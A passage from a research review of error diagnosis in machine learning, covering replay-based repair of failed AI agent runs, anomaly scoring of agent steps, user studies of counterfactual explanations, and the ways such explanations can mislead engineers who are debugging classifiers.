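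|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the complaint | | | |
| 2 | Looked up the order | | | |
| 3 | Opened last year's policy, which says 10% | Open the current policy | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | Refunded €8 | Refund €12 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | Emailed the customer and finished | | | |

Repairing either step 3 or step 4 rescues the task. If the agent opens the current policy at step 3, it usually works out the right refund by itself, and if someone corrects the refund at step 4, the outdated policy no longer affects the result. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, step 3 is decisive because it comes first. Naagarajan and Streif instead look for the step after which the goal is out of reach, which is step 4 because the shop won't issue a second refund. Repairing step 4 also works more reliably, but it wouldn't help the next customer, because the agent would probably use the outdated policy again.

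A repair can work even at a step where nothing went wrong. For example, opening the current policy at step 1, before reading the complaint, might also have made the run succeed. A successful replay shows that the replacement was enough to change the outcome, not that the original action was a mistake.

### Scoring a repair by rerunning the agent

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use reruns like these to grade diagnoses. Their agents work in a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue by itself. The score for replacing action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

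$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th rerun succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second term is a placebo, which repeats the agent's own action at the same step. In the invented run, the repair at step 3 scores 80% − 20% = 60 points, and the one at step 4 scores 100.

Thirteen models were tested on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but because there were so few failures, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant. Five of the failures were not fixed by any model's repair.

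One of their real runs resembles the invented example. The agent took 44 steps and failed because an email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the task then succeeded in four or five of five reruns, compared with one for the placebo. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five reruns succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, a correction that someone reading only the log could easily have found convincing, but all five reruns failed, whereas three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

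Scoring the models by how often they agreed with the majority would have given a different ranking. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but its repairs ranked eighth.

A failed repair is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the diagnosis may still be right. Ma and colleagues edit an agent's plan or instructions at a suspected step and rerun it three times. Their edits rescued 18% of attempts on the Who&When tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on maths problems. On the harder tasks, about 60% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agent didn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and fixed the handling of PDF files,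 edits of the same kind rescued three such cases.

Researchers can also change what the agent has read instead of what it did. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues on false claims in maths and logic problems. They presented identically worded claims either as the model's own thoughts or as messages from other sources, such as a user or a tool. Moving a claim out of the model's own thoughts raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. Rewording the claim could not have revealed that its placement caused this difference.

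### Chance and imperfect copies

A language model can act differently each time it runs, so a failed task may succeed on a second attempt without any repair. In one dataset that Canale and Soulis cite, plain reruns succeeded for 6.9% of failures. In their own test, restarting from a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though they had selected failures that the agent repeated consistently. The agent's chance of recovering evidently depends on where it restarts, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the repair.

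Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of three reruns succeed. If the agent has a probability $p$ of succeeding anyway, a useless edit passes this test with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p$ = 0.069 this is 1.4%, but with $p$ = 0.277 it is 19%. These values of $p$ come from other agents and tasks, so they may not apply to Ma and colleagues' results. But an engineer can't tell how much a validated diagnosis is worth without knowing how often the agent would have succeeded anyway.

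The restored copy can also differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so the tool failures in the copies differed from those in the live run. Saving that position as well made every copy match the live run.

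Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault, as would checking only the final result, which was the same in every case. The experiment used a fixed program in place of the agent, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect a language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no replay method that reports how often its restored runs match the original. Canale and Soulis check that every earlier observation is identical before they change anything, and their simulated shop has no random tool failures. Identical observations can't be guaranteed for an agent that uses the live web, because a page may have changed since the failure.

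### The cost of replay

The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's test had 66 steps on average. Trying one replacement at every step, with five reruns and five placebos each, would take 660 partial runs to explain a single failure, and each step usually has many possible replacements. Replay methods therefore have a model guess which step caused the failure, then test only that guess. Canale and Soulis used only small agents because they estimate that rerunning a frontier model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing.

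*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) diagnoses errors in what an agent keeps in its working context. It uses replay only when comparing successful and failed runs is inconclusive, and it replays a single decision rather than the whole task because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Testing one decision takes less compute and gives a result that is easier to interpret, but it can't show whether the better decision would have made the task succeed.

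### Errors with several joint causes

Suppose the refund agent also emails the wrong customer, and does so again in every rerun. Correcting only the refund or only the email would then not make the task succeed, so no step meets the definition of decisive, although both mistakes clearly matter. This may be common, since Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of 143 annotated runs in the TRAIL benchmark contain more than one error, with an average of four.

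*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the credit among steps using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each step's credit is its average contribution to success over every possible order of correcting the steps. If both the refund and the email need correcting, success comes only when the second of the two is corrected. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5 credit. In Shah's test on an artificial model with two interacting steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0, close to the correct values. The published tests cover only artificial models.

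However, the credits don't show how the causes combine. In the original refund run, correcting either the policy or the refund was enough. If each repair always worked, the first one made would bring success, and each would again get 0.5. An engineer would see the same two numbers whether she had to fix both steps or only one, so she also needs the results of making each repair separately.

### Unusual steps

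Exception-based methods for agents look for steps that differ from normal behaviour. Naagarajan and Streif use steps from successful runs as the reference group. If $h_t$ is the list of $d$ latent features that the agent computes just before step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations of those features in the reference group, the step's score is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

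Each run gets the score of its most unusual step. On customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, this score had a 0.787 chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one, compared with 0.640 for transcript length. The score is less useful as an alarm: if 5% of runs fail, a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs would produce alerts of which only a quarter are real failures.

Naming the decisive step worked much worse. For one agent, the most unusual step matched the label in 53% of airline failures and 12% of shop failures, while always naming the last step matched it in 88% and 96%. But most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up and no single action caused the failure. The label then marks where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and for those the last-step rule did little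 better than chance. The comparison therefore reflects how the failures were labelled more than how useful unusual steps are, though it gives no reason to think that the most unusual step is usually the decisive one.

Other methods differ in what they compare. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains an autoencoder on agents' plans and flags those that don't suit the task or are badly structured. It caught 86% to 92% of the failures in external benchmarks, but this result is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. *TrajAD* (2026) also tries to locate the faulty step, so that the agent can return to it instead of starting again. It reports that general-purpose models are even worse at locating the step than at detecting an anomaly. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) builds its reference group from failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step.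 Such runs are easy to collect, but the group mixes the original errors with their consequences.

If successful runs seldom open last year's policy, that step would stand out in the refund run, while a refund of €8 would look like any other. An unusualness score would then flag step 3 and miss the equally effective repair at step 4. The score could still reduce the amount of replay, since testing one replacement at each of the five most unusual steps would take 50 partial runs instead of 660.

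## Do these explanations help people understand errors?

A replay can show that a repair makes an agent's run succeed even if nobody understands the error. Most of the other tests so far were also calculations rather than experiments with readers. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 reported any user evaluation and about 7% compared alternative methods. The existing user studies measure different things, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

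### Feeling, predicting and relying

An engineer who reads that a network misclassified an 8 because its upper loop was open may feel that she now understands the mistake, and a questionnaire can record that feeling. To test her understanding, a researcher can show her new 8s and ask her to predict the network's output for each. The researcher can also show her the network's answers to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

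Someone can predict most of a model's outputs without being able to predict its errors. The digit network in Delaney and colleagues' study classified 98.93% of the test images correctly. A person who named the digit she saw would therefore predict the network's output about 99% of the time but miss every error. A prediction test measures how well people anticipate errors only if it includes many of them.

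A lot of recent research measures how people rate or choose between counterfactuals, rather than prediction or reliance. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses how 206 people rated counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and for seven qualities, such as feasibility and completeness. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a study in which 41 people spent two days on realistic credit applications, to learn how people choose between counterfactuals. This research is useful to a bank deciding what to tell a customer it has refused, who wants a change she can manage. Someone explaining an error wants to know what went wrong instead.

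### Asking people to correct the image

Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce counterfactuals themselves, whereas most user studies ask people to respond to finished explanations. They picked 50 digits at random from the 107 that their network had misclassified, and 42 computer science students edited all 50 on a screen with a pen and an eraser. The students saw the network's answer and the correct one for each image, and were told to change the image to help the program label it correctly. Five students did the same for 30 misclassified doodles. The researchers averaged the edited versions of each image and compared the result with the output of four algorithms: the smallest-change search, CEM, the class-prototype method and Revise.

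People changed the digits significantly more than three of the algorithms did. The exception, Revise, changed them more than people did by Manhattan distance and about as much by straight-line distance. The table compares people's edits with those of the best algorithm on each plausibility measure described earlier.

| Measure | Digits, people | Digits, best algorithm | Doodles, people | Doodles, best algorithm |
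|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout average (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Dropout spread (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Local outlier factor (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Substitutability (higher is better) | 50.05 | 49.25 | 55.98 | 49.42 |

People scored best in six of the ten comparisons, though two of the six were very close. The difference was clearest in the dropout average, where the network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.94 for people's digits, so most of their edits went well past the decision boundary. Delaney and colleagues also found that people's edits were more similar than any algorithm's to typical members of the correct class, as the network represents them.

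The network had classified a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades. Three of the algorithms changed a few pixels in ways that nobody would notice, and another, Revise, returned nothing. People also filled in the missing parts of an unfinished pizza that the network had classified as a mushroom.

These scores are harder to interpret because they were given to averaged drawings, which nobody drew. Averaging can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, since an average image is never farther from the original than the individual edited images are on average. It could have made the images more plausible by removing one person's odd strokes, or less plausible by blurring strokes that people placed differently.

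### Why did people change so much?

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical members of the correct class, but their participants drew digits and never chose between two explanations. The instructions also gave them a good reason to draw clearly, since the obvious way to help a program recognise a 5 is to make it neater.

Delaney and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and told half of the digit group to make "the smallest possible changes needed". These 21 students made significantly smaller edits than the other 21, but their edits were still larger than the algorithms'. The researchers take this as further evidence that people don't think in minimal edits.

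A simpler explanation is that the students didn't know where the decision boundary was. The algorithms reran the classifier as they searched, but the students had only the original prediction, as far as the published procedure shows. In the pear example, the round pear needed an elongation of just over 1.5. Someone who couldn't run the classifier couldn't know that, and it would be sensible for them to suggest something nearer the average of 3. People who are asked for the smallest change that works, but can't check what works, will leave a safety margin in their edits.

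The pen made very small edits difficult too. The tool enlarged each image from 28 × 28 pixels to 600 × 600, so one original pixel covered a square about 21 pixels wide. Participants could add or remove ink, but they could hardly have changed hundreds of pixels by amounts too small to see, as a search for the smallest change does. A fairer test would show people the network's prediction after every stroke and ask them to stop when it changed. If they kept drawing after the prediction was right, that would be much better evidence that they wanted a typical digit.

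The drawings show what people consider a sensible correction, and an explanation that looks nothing like that will probably be hard to follow. But the participants saw only the network's wrong answers, not what it relied on to reach them. They added rotor blades because helicopters have them. The network might have called the drawing a mushroom because of the shape of the cabin, and adding a clear enough rotor could still have changed its answer.

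The participants added ink more often than they erased it, which fits Byrne's earlier finding that people tend to imagine adding things to a situation rather than removing them. If people seldom think of removing things, they may overlook errors caused by something extra in the picture. For example, when another network classified the checked coat as a shirt, the useful counterfactual removed the checks.

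In a later abstract, Delaney and colleagues attribute the difference between people and algorithms to "explanation goals". This seems a better account than a general preference for typical examples, because it allows that the same person might draw different counterfactuals for different purposes. The study didn't include PIECE, whose full version also goes past the boundary towards typical values, so we don't know how closely its images resemble what people draw.

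### Examples from the correct class

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) tested explanations on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a program tries to guess what it is. Some users saw "normative" explanations, training drawings of the object they had tried to draw. Others saw "comparative" explanations, similar drawings of other objects. If the program failed to recognise an avocado, the user might see either more avocados or a pear and a potato.

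After the program failed, users who had seen normative examples felt they understood it better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions of the program. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed its limitations and surprised people. Delaney and colleagues add that seeing examples from several other classes at once may have confused users. They also note that neither kind of explanation had any effect when the program had guessed correctly.

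Delaney and colleagues count the comparative examples as counterfactuals and treat the result as a failure of counterfactuals. That label makes sense when the program guesses correctly. But when it gets a drawing of an avocado wrong, the target class is avocado, which is the class the normative examples belong to. The normative examples are then much like the nearest unlike neighbours described earlier, except that a counterfactual would have to be a drawing the program recognises, and preferably one close to the user's own. On this reading, the study is mildly encouraging about counterfactuals for errors.

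This result is evidence only about whether users felt they understood the program, since nobody asked them to predict which avocado drawings it would recognise next. Oddly, seeing some of the program's training data made people think more highly of it just after it had failed. They may have decided that their own drawing was partly to blame, which could have been true.

An example can also make a mistake seem more correct than it is. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 people who judged the output of a digit classifier. When they saw similar training cases as explanations, they rated its misclassifications as more correct. This could happen with Kenny and Keane's 6, which a network classified as a 1. If the nearest training image is a 1 that looks rather like the 6, the network's answer no longer seems absurd. A correctness rating can't distinguish a reader who rightly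 finds the mistake understandable from one who wrongly thinks the answer is nearly right.

Choosing more typical examples may reduce the problem. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared the nearest training examples with examples more representative of their class, using participants who didn't know the subject. Participants rated misclassifications as less correct when they saw the representative examples (2.49 on average) than when they saw the nearest ones (2.83). Their ratings of correct predictions were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. They were also faster with the representative examples, taking 12.9 seconds instead of 15.7.

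This is probably because the nearest examples are the ones most like the misclassified case, so they make the prediction look reasonable. A typical member of the predicted class makes the mismatch easier to see. The improvement is small, and the study compares two kinds of example with each other, so it doesn't show whether either is better than no example. Still, the study measures whether people notice errors, which is important.

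### Insulin advice

In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 45 people each. Participants imagined having diabetes, and a fictitious program advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. The researchers measured how well participants felt they understood the program, how well they could predict its advice, and how much they relied on it. One group saw rules that gave the value, such as a temperature, at which the advice would have changed. Another saw two similar past cases, one with the same advice and one with the opposite advice. A third saw no explanation.

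In the first experiment, participants studied 18 cases and then predicted the program's advice in 30 new ones. They also named the factor that had decided each case. People without explanations named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The rules significantly increased this rate, but the examples did not. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the advice.

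People who had seen the rules felt they understood the program better. But across all participants, the correlation between felt understanding and correct predictions was −0.007, or almost zero. The experiment had only about 15 people per group, so it could have missed a modest improvement in prediction. A true correlation of about 0.3 is also still possible with so few people.

The program in the first experiment was always right. In the second, its advice was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For instance, the correct rule called for a higher dose above 26 °C, but the program applied it only above 31 °C, so it could give the wrong advice at 28 °C. During the learning phase, participants found out after each decision whether it had been correct.

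To recognise this error in a new case, a participant needed to know both temperatures. A rule could tell her about the 31, but she had to work out the 26 from the feedback. This is a general difficulty with explaining errors to people who don't know the right answer. A counterfactual describes what the model does, and an error is a difference between what it does and what it should do. Anyone can recognise an 8, so an explanation of a misread digit only has to describe what the model does. With insulin doses, and with most predictions people would want a machine's help with, the reader may not know what the model should do either.

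Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly changed the number of correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. Their measure counts all the advice that people followed, right or wrong, so this conclusion takes an extra step. Let $\Delta R$ be the additional pieces of right advice that people follow because of an explanation, and $\Delta W$ the additional pieces of wrong advice. With only two possible doses, following right advice always gives a correct decision and following wrong advice never does. So

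$$\text{change in advice followed} = \Delta R + \Delta W \qquad \text{change in correct decisions} = \Delta R - \Delta W$$

Suppose an explanation leads someone to follow three more of 30 pieces of advice without changing the number of correct decisions. Then half of the extra advice they followed was wrong ($\Delta R = \Delta W = 1.5$). In the experiment, correct decisions rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance, so the wrong share was probably somewhat below half. The paper's conclusion is reasonable, but counting right and wrong advice separately would have made it stronger.

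### Predicting the model

Other studies of prediction have had different results. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Warren and others with a simulated app that advised people about drinking and driving. Participants who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted the app's decisions in new cases better than those who had seen causal explanations or no explanations. So people can learn something about a model from counterfactuals, at least in a simple enough setting.

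A larger study found no such benefit. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. One group saw a single counterfactual (one changed version of the house), another saw a range of values for each feature, a third saw importance scores for the features, and a fourth saw no explanation.

In the first part, participants saw the model's price for a house and estimated the true price. Those given intervals came significantly closer than those given no explanation, while those given single counterfactuals did not (p = 0.079). In the second part, participants saw only the house and guessed the model's price. No kind of explanation made a significant difference.

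Röber and colleagues treat the first part as a measure of understanding, but it could just reflect how closely people followed the model. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so moving their estimates towards the model's price would usually have improved them, whether or not they understood where that price came from. The last part of the study, in which people could choose between the model's estimate and their own, supports this reading. The interval group chose the model's estimate significantly more often than the control group did, provided they could see all the features of the house. The second part is a better test of understanding because the model's price was hidden.

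The abstract also claims that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations". Intervals did better than no explanation, and single counterfactuals did not do significantly better than no explanation. But the differences between the explanations were not significant, so the study is not good evidence that intervals work better than single counterfactuals.

Part of the trouble may be that counterfactuals are hard to reason about. Delaney and colleagues cite a study by Lage and others in which people took longer to answer counterfactual questions, found them more difficult and got more of them wrong. In the sales-forecast study by Lucic and colleagues, people also gave fewer correct answers when they had to change the inputs than when they had to predict the outcome.

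The most useful experimental design for studying errors comes from research on heat maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted the output of a classifier trained on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs. Because of the bias, people who relied on their own knowledge of dogs would predict the output badly, which deals with the problem of the 99% accurate network. After five practice images, participants predicted the output for seven new ones. Those given heat maps that contained no information about the classifier did worse than those given no explanation.

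Few studies of counterfactuals include a group like that. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people learned from the content of an explanation or just paid more attention because there was something extra to look at. Some published comparisons are also too small to support firm conclusions. Akula and colleagues tested CoCoX on 20 experts but divided them among ten conditions. As Delaney and colleagues point out, the favourable result among experts rests on two people looking at five images each.

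### Relying on the right answers

Measuring appropriate reliance requires separating the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recorded people's answers before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion differed from their first answer, people switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones only to some extent.

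A good explanation of an error should widen the gap between how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. If it raised both percentages by ten points, people would rely on the AI more without being any better at spotting its mistakes. Measuring only how often people follow the AI overall can't distinguish these two outcomes. For example, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them in neutral terms than when they saw the prediction alone. This shows that the explanations were persuasive, but whether they helped depends on which predictions people followed.

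Explanations don't always have this effect. *Show me the evidence* (2026) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appear to describe the same experiment, in which people checked factual claims with the help of an AI. The explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they supported the AI's verdict or its level of certainty. People found them more helpful than no explanation, but followed the AI's wrong advice about as often as people who saw none.

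*Show me the evidence* suggests that explanations tied to evidence may make flawed arguments easier to notice. Some participants reported catching errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence. These were written explanations of an AI's verdict, not counterfactuals, but a counterfactual can be even easier to check if the reader can run the classifier. Participants in the insulin and house-price studies could not do this.

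## When do these explanations mislead someone who is debugging?

An engineer who can rerun the classifier can confirm that an edit corrects a prediction, but she can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a harmless mole with hairs across it as melanoma. A counterfactual search removes the hairs, and the classifier returns the correct label. If she concludes that the classifier has trouble with hair and needs more pictures of hairy skin, she may be wrong for several reasons, most of which she can't see in the edited image.

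### Several edits that all work

Softening the mole's edge or slightly changing the surrounding skin colour might also have corrected the prediction. All three edits are valid counterfactuals, but they suggest different faults. Canizales and colleagues found hundreds of minimal explanations for each misclassified truck. When a search returns only one explanation, the choice depends on the search's distance measure, penalties and starting point, which are unrelated to where the fault lies.

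*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls a counterfactual "true" if it changes a feature that really determines the class, and "false" if it changes a confounder, a feature that is only correlated with the class. These names are confusing for debugging, because a "false" counterfactual correctly describes the classifier and is the kind that exposes a spurious correlation. If the engineer sees only the edit to the mole's edge, she may never learn that the classifier also relies on hair.

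A single edit to a confounder is weak evidence too. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell apart two invented animals that differ in the position of their legs. They made the animals' colour and the shape of their body blocks correlate with the class, but left the background unrelated to it. They changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the prediction flipped. The last column shows the fraction of the change in the classifier's score that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

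| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Changing the background flipped predictions almost as often as changing the shape, but it pushed the score in no consistent direction, whereas changing the animal's colour mostly did. For one of the images that flipped, a search could return a counterfactual that changes only the background, and a viewer would reasonably suspect a background bias. Collecting several different edits and trying each one on many images would show which features have a consistent effect.

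### Features that move together

Browne and Swift quote Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual explanation, which includes the condition "and all other variables had remained constant". In the accompanying example, a customer was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. It is hard to hold everything else constant when one variable depends on another.

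Suppose the bank's classifier uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and accepts a customer when this score reaches zero:

$$s = \frac{\text{income}}{1000} - 50 \times \frac{\text{debt}}{\text{income}} - 25$$

The customer earns £30,000 and owes £12,000, so the ratio is 0.4 and the score is 30 − 20 − 25 = −15. A search that treats the ratio as a separate variable keeps it at 0.4 and finds that she needs to earn £45,000. But at that income, a ratio of 0.4 means a debt of £18,000. With her actual debt, £40,000 would be enough, because the ratio would fall to 0.3 and the score would be 40 − 15 − 25 = 0. If the refusal was a mistake, an engineer who reads the £45,000 counterfactual will think the classifier requires £5,000 more income from this customer than it does.

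The corrections that Lucic and colleagues' program suggested for one large store had the same weakness, because they changed the floor area but not the number of transactions. If a program calculates one feature from another, recalculating it after every edit fixes the problem. If two features are only correlated, there may be no right answer about what else should change. Holding the ratio fixed can show how the classifier uses its income input, but not what would have happened to the customer. The engineer should therefore write down what each edit held fixed.

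### Edits with no support in the training data

A classifier returns a class for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Its predictions on those inputs depend on how it happens to extrapolate, and a search for a counterfactual can end on one of them. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021) gives an example from a video game in which the player steers a submarine. To explain why a program chose one action rather than another, the paper's generator drew a scene with two submarines, although no scene in the training data had more than one.

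In 2019, Thibault Laugel and colleagues proposed a test for such cases. They call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class and the prediction never changes along that path. The test catches isolated pockets where the classifier predicts the target class for no good reason.

The test doesn't catch everything. The pear classifier from earlier accepts a fruit with an elongation of 0 and a greenness of 7, both more than three standard deviations from the average pear. This absurd fruit passes the test because the decision boundary is a straight line, so all accepted fruits lie on the same side and a straight path connects it to an ordinary pear. The distance to real members of the target class is therefore also worth checking. An edit that fails either check still shows how the classifier treats strange inputs,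 but it is poor evidence about why the classifier got the original input wrong.

### Unstable and manipulated explanations

Many searches start at the original image and follow the slope of a loss, so two nearly identical images can lead to quite different counterfactuals. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that someone can exploit this by training a classifier whose counterfactuals seem to require similar changes from two groups of people. After a small, prearranged change to one group's inputs, the search finds much easier changes for that group. An auditor who compared only the counterfactuals for unaltered inputs would judge the classifier fair.

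An engineer debugging her own classifier has little reason to suspect manipulation, but unstable explanations can still mislead her. She can check for instability by repeating the search from different starting points, on slightly altered copies of the image, and with a different method. An edit that recurs is a better lead than one that appears once. Agreement across these runs doesn't prove that an explanation is right, though, because methods that share a generator will share its biases. Some explanations are also stable for the wrong reason. Without its constraints, for example, Abid and colleagues' method would give misclassified zebras nearly identical concept rankings.

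Someone auditing another company's model needs to choose the cases and run the search for explanations herself, because a supplier who picks the examples can mislead her without manipulating the classifier.

### Errors that are really wrong labels

Guo found that 28% of one classifier's apparent errors were due to wrong labels, and a counterfactual search will explain such cases as if the classifier had made a mistake. To prevent this, someone should relabel the image before anyone explains it, without seeing the old label or the prediction. The relabelled sample should also include images that the classifier seemed to get right, because relabelling only the apparent errors can lower the error count but can't raise it. Suppose there are 100 apparent errors among 1,000 images, and new labels show that the classifier was right about 28 of them. That leaves 72 errors. But if 18 of the 900 apparent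 successes also had wrong labels, which the classifier matched, the true number is 90.

### Why correcting the input doesn't locate the fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model, or the input at the time of use. Any of these faults can cause a misclassification that changing the input would correct. A counterfactual of the input changes only the input, so it can't show whether the training data or the model needs repair.

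Some faults planned for a new benchmark make this concrete. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe a program that learns to collect treasure on a grid, where a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one is worth 1. They propose breaking it in several ways, including these three:

- Training cuts off high rewards, so that large and small treasures count the same.
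- Someone has set the value of a large treasure to 1.5 instead of 10.
- The program discounts future rewards too heavily, multiplying them by 0.3 for each step of delay instead of 0.99.

With the third fault, a large treasure three steps away is worth 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27, less than the 0.3 for a small one that is one step away. All three faults can make the program choose small treasures nearby over large ones farther away. In each case, moving a large treasure right next to the program would probably make it choose that one. The same counterfactual therefore fits all three faults, which need different repairs, so an engineer has to examine or change the training code to find out which fault she has.

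Abid and colleagues make a similar point with two imagined users. A pathologist finds that a downloaded classifier does badly on his images because their hues differ from those in the training data, and he fixes this by adjusting the colours before classification. A dermatologist learns that her classifier fails at another hospital, where patients have different skin colours and ages, and she needs more varied training images. A counterfactual that changed the colour would have corrected individual errors for both.

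Explanations that change the input can mislead a developer when the fault is in the training data. In an example from *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016), a classifier calls a car an animal because a faulty script labelled all five cars in the training set as animals. Making the car look more like a truck might correct the prediction, but it wouldn't fix the script. Changing the label of one training image makes no difference either. The developer finds the cause only by changing the labels of several images at once and retraining.

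Editing an image doesn't repair the classifier either. Its weights stay the same, so it will misclassify the next such image. A developer can turn the edit into a repair by applying it to every image before classification, as the pathologist did, or by retraining the classifier on the edited images.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several ways of repairing image classifiers that had learned spurious correlations from small datasets. Retraining on counterfactuals improved performance on new data most consistently. Bender helped develop that method, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

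Someone also has to decide which counterfactuals to train on, because an edit that changes the image's true class would teach the classifier something false if the image kept its old label. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees each image next to its counterfactual and decides whether to keep the counterfactual. The paper includes a control that keeps or discards counterfactuals at random, to check whether the person's judgement helped or any extra images would have worked as well.

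### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can plant a fault in a model and check whether an explanation leads people to it. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which birds always appeared against sky and dogs against bamboo. Heat maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. The researchers then asked 54 people to rate models from 1 (definitely not ready to sell) to 5 (definitely ready). For a model with a background fault, the median rating was 2 with two kinds of heat map and 3 with another, so participants were doubtful but did not firmly reject it. They did reject a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they saw its wrong predictions.

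Anyone who suspected the background could read those heat maps easily. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when nobody knows what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They tested heat maps, concept scores and rankings of influential training images, but not counterfactuals.

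When an image contained the tag, the heat maps highlighted it, but they also tended to do so for sound models that ignored the tag. When the image had no tag, the explanations of faulty and sound models were too similar to raise suspicion. The methods did poorly with the blur even when the researchers knew it was there.

The study also included 200 people, some of whom had been warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives their median ratings on the same five-point scale.

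| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

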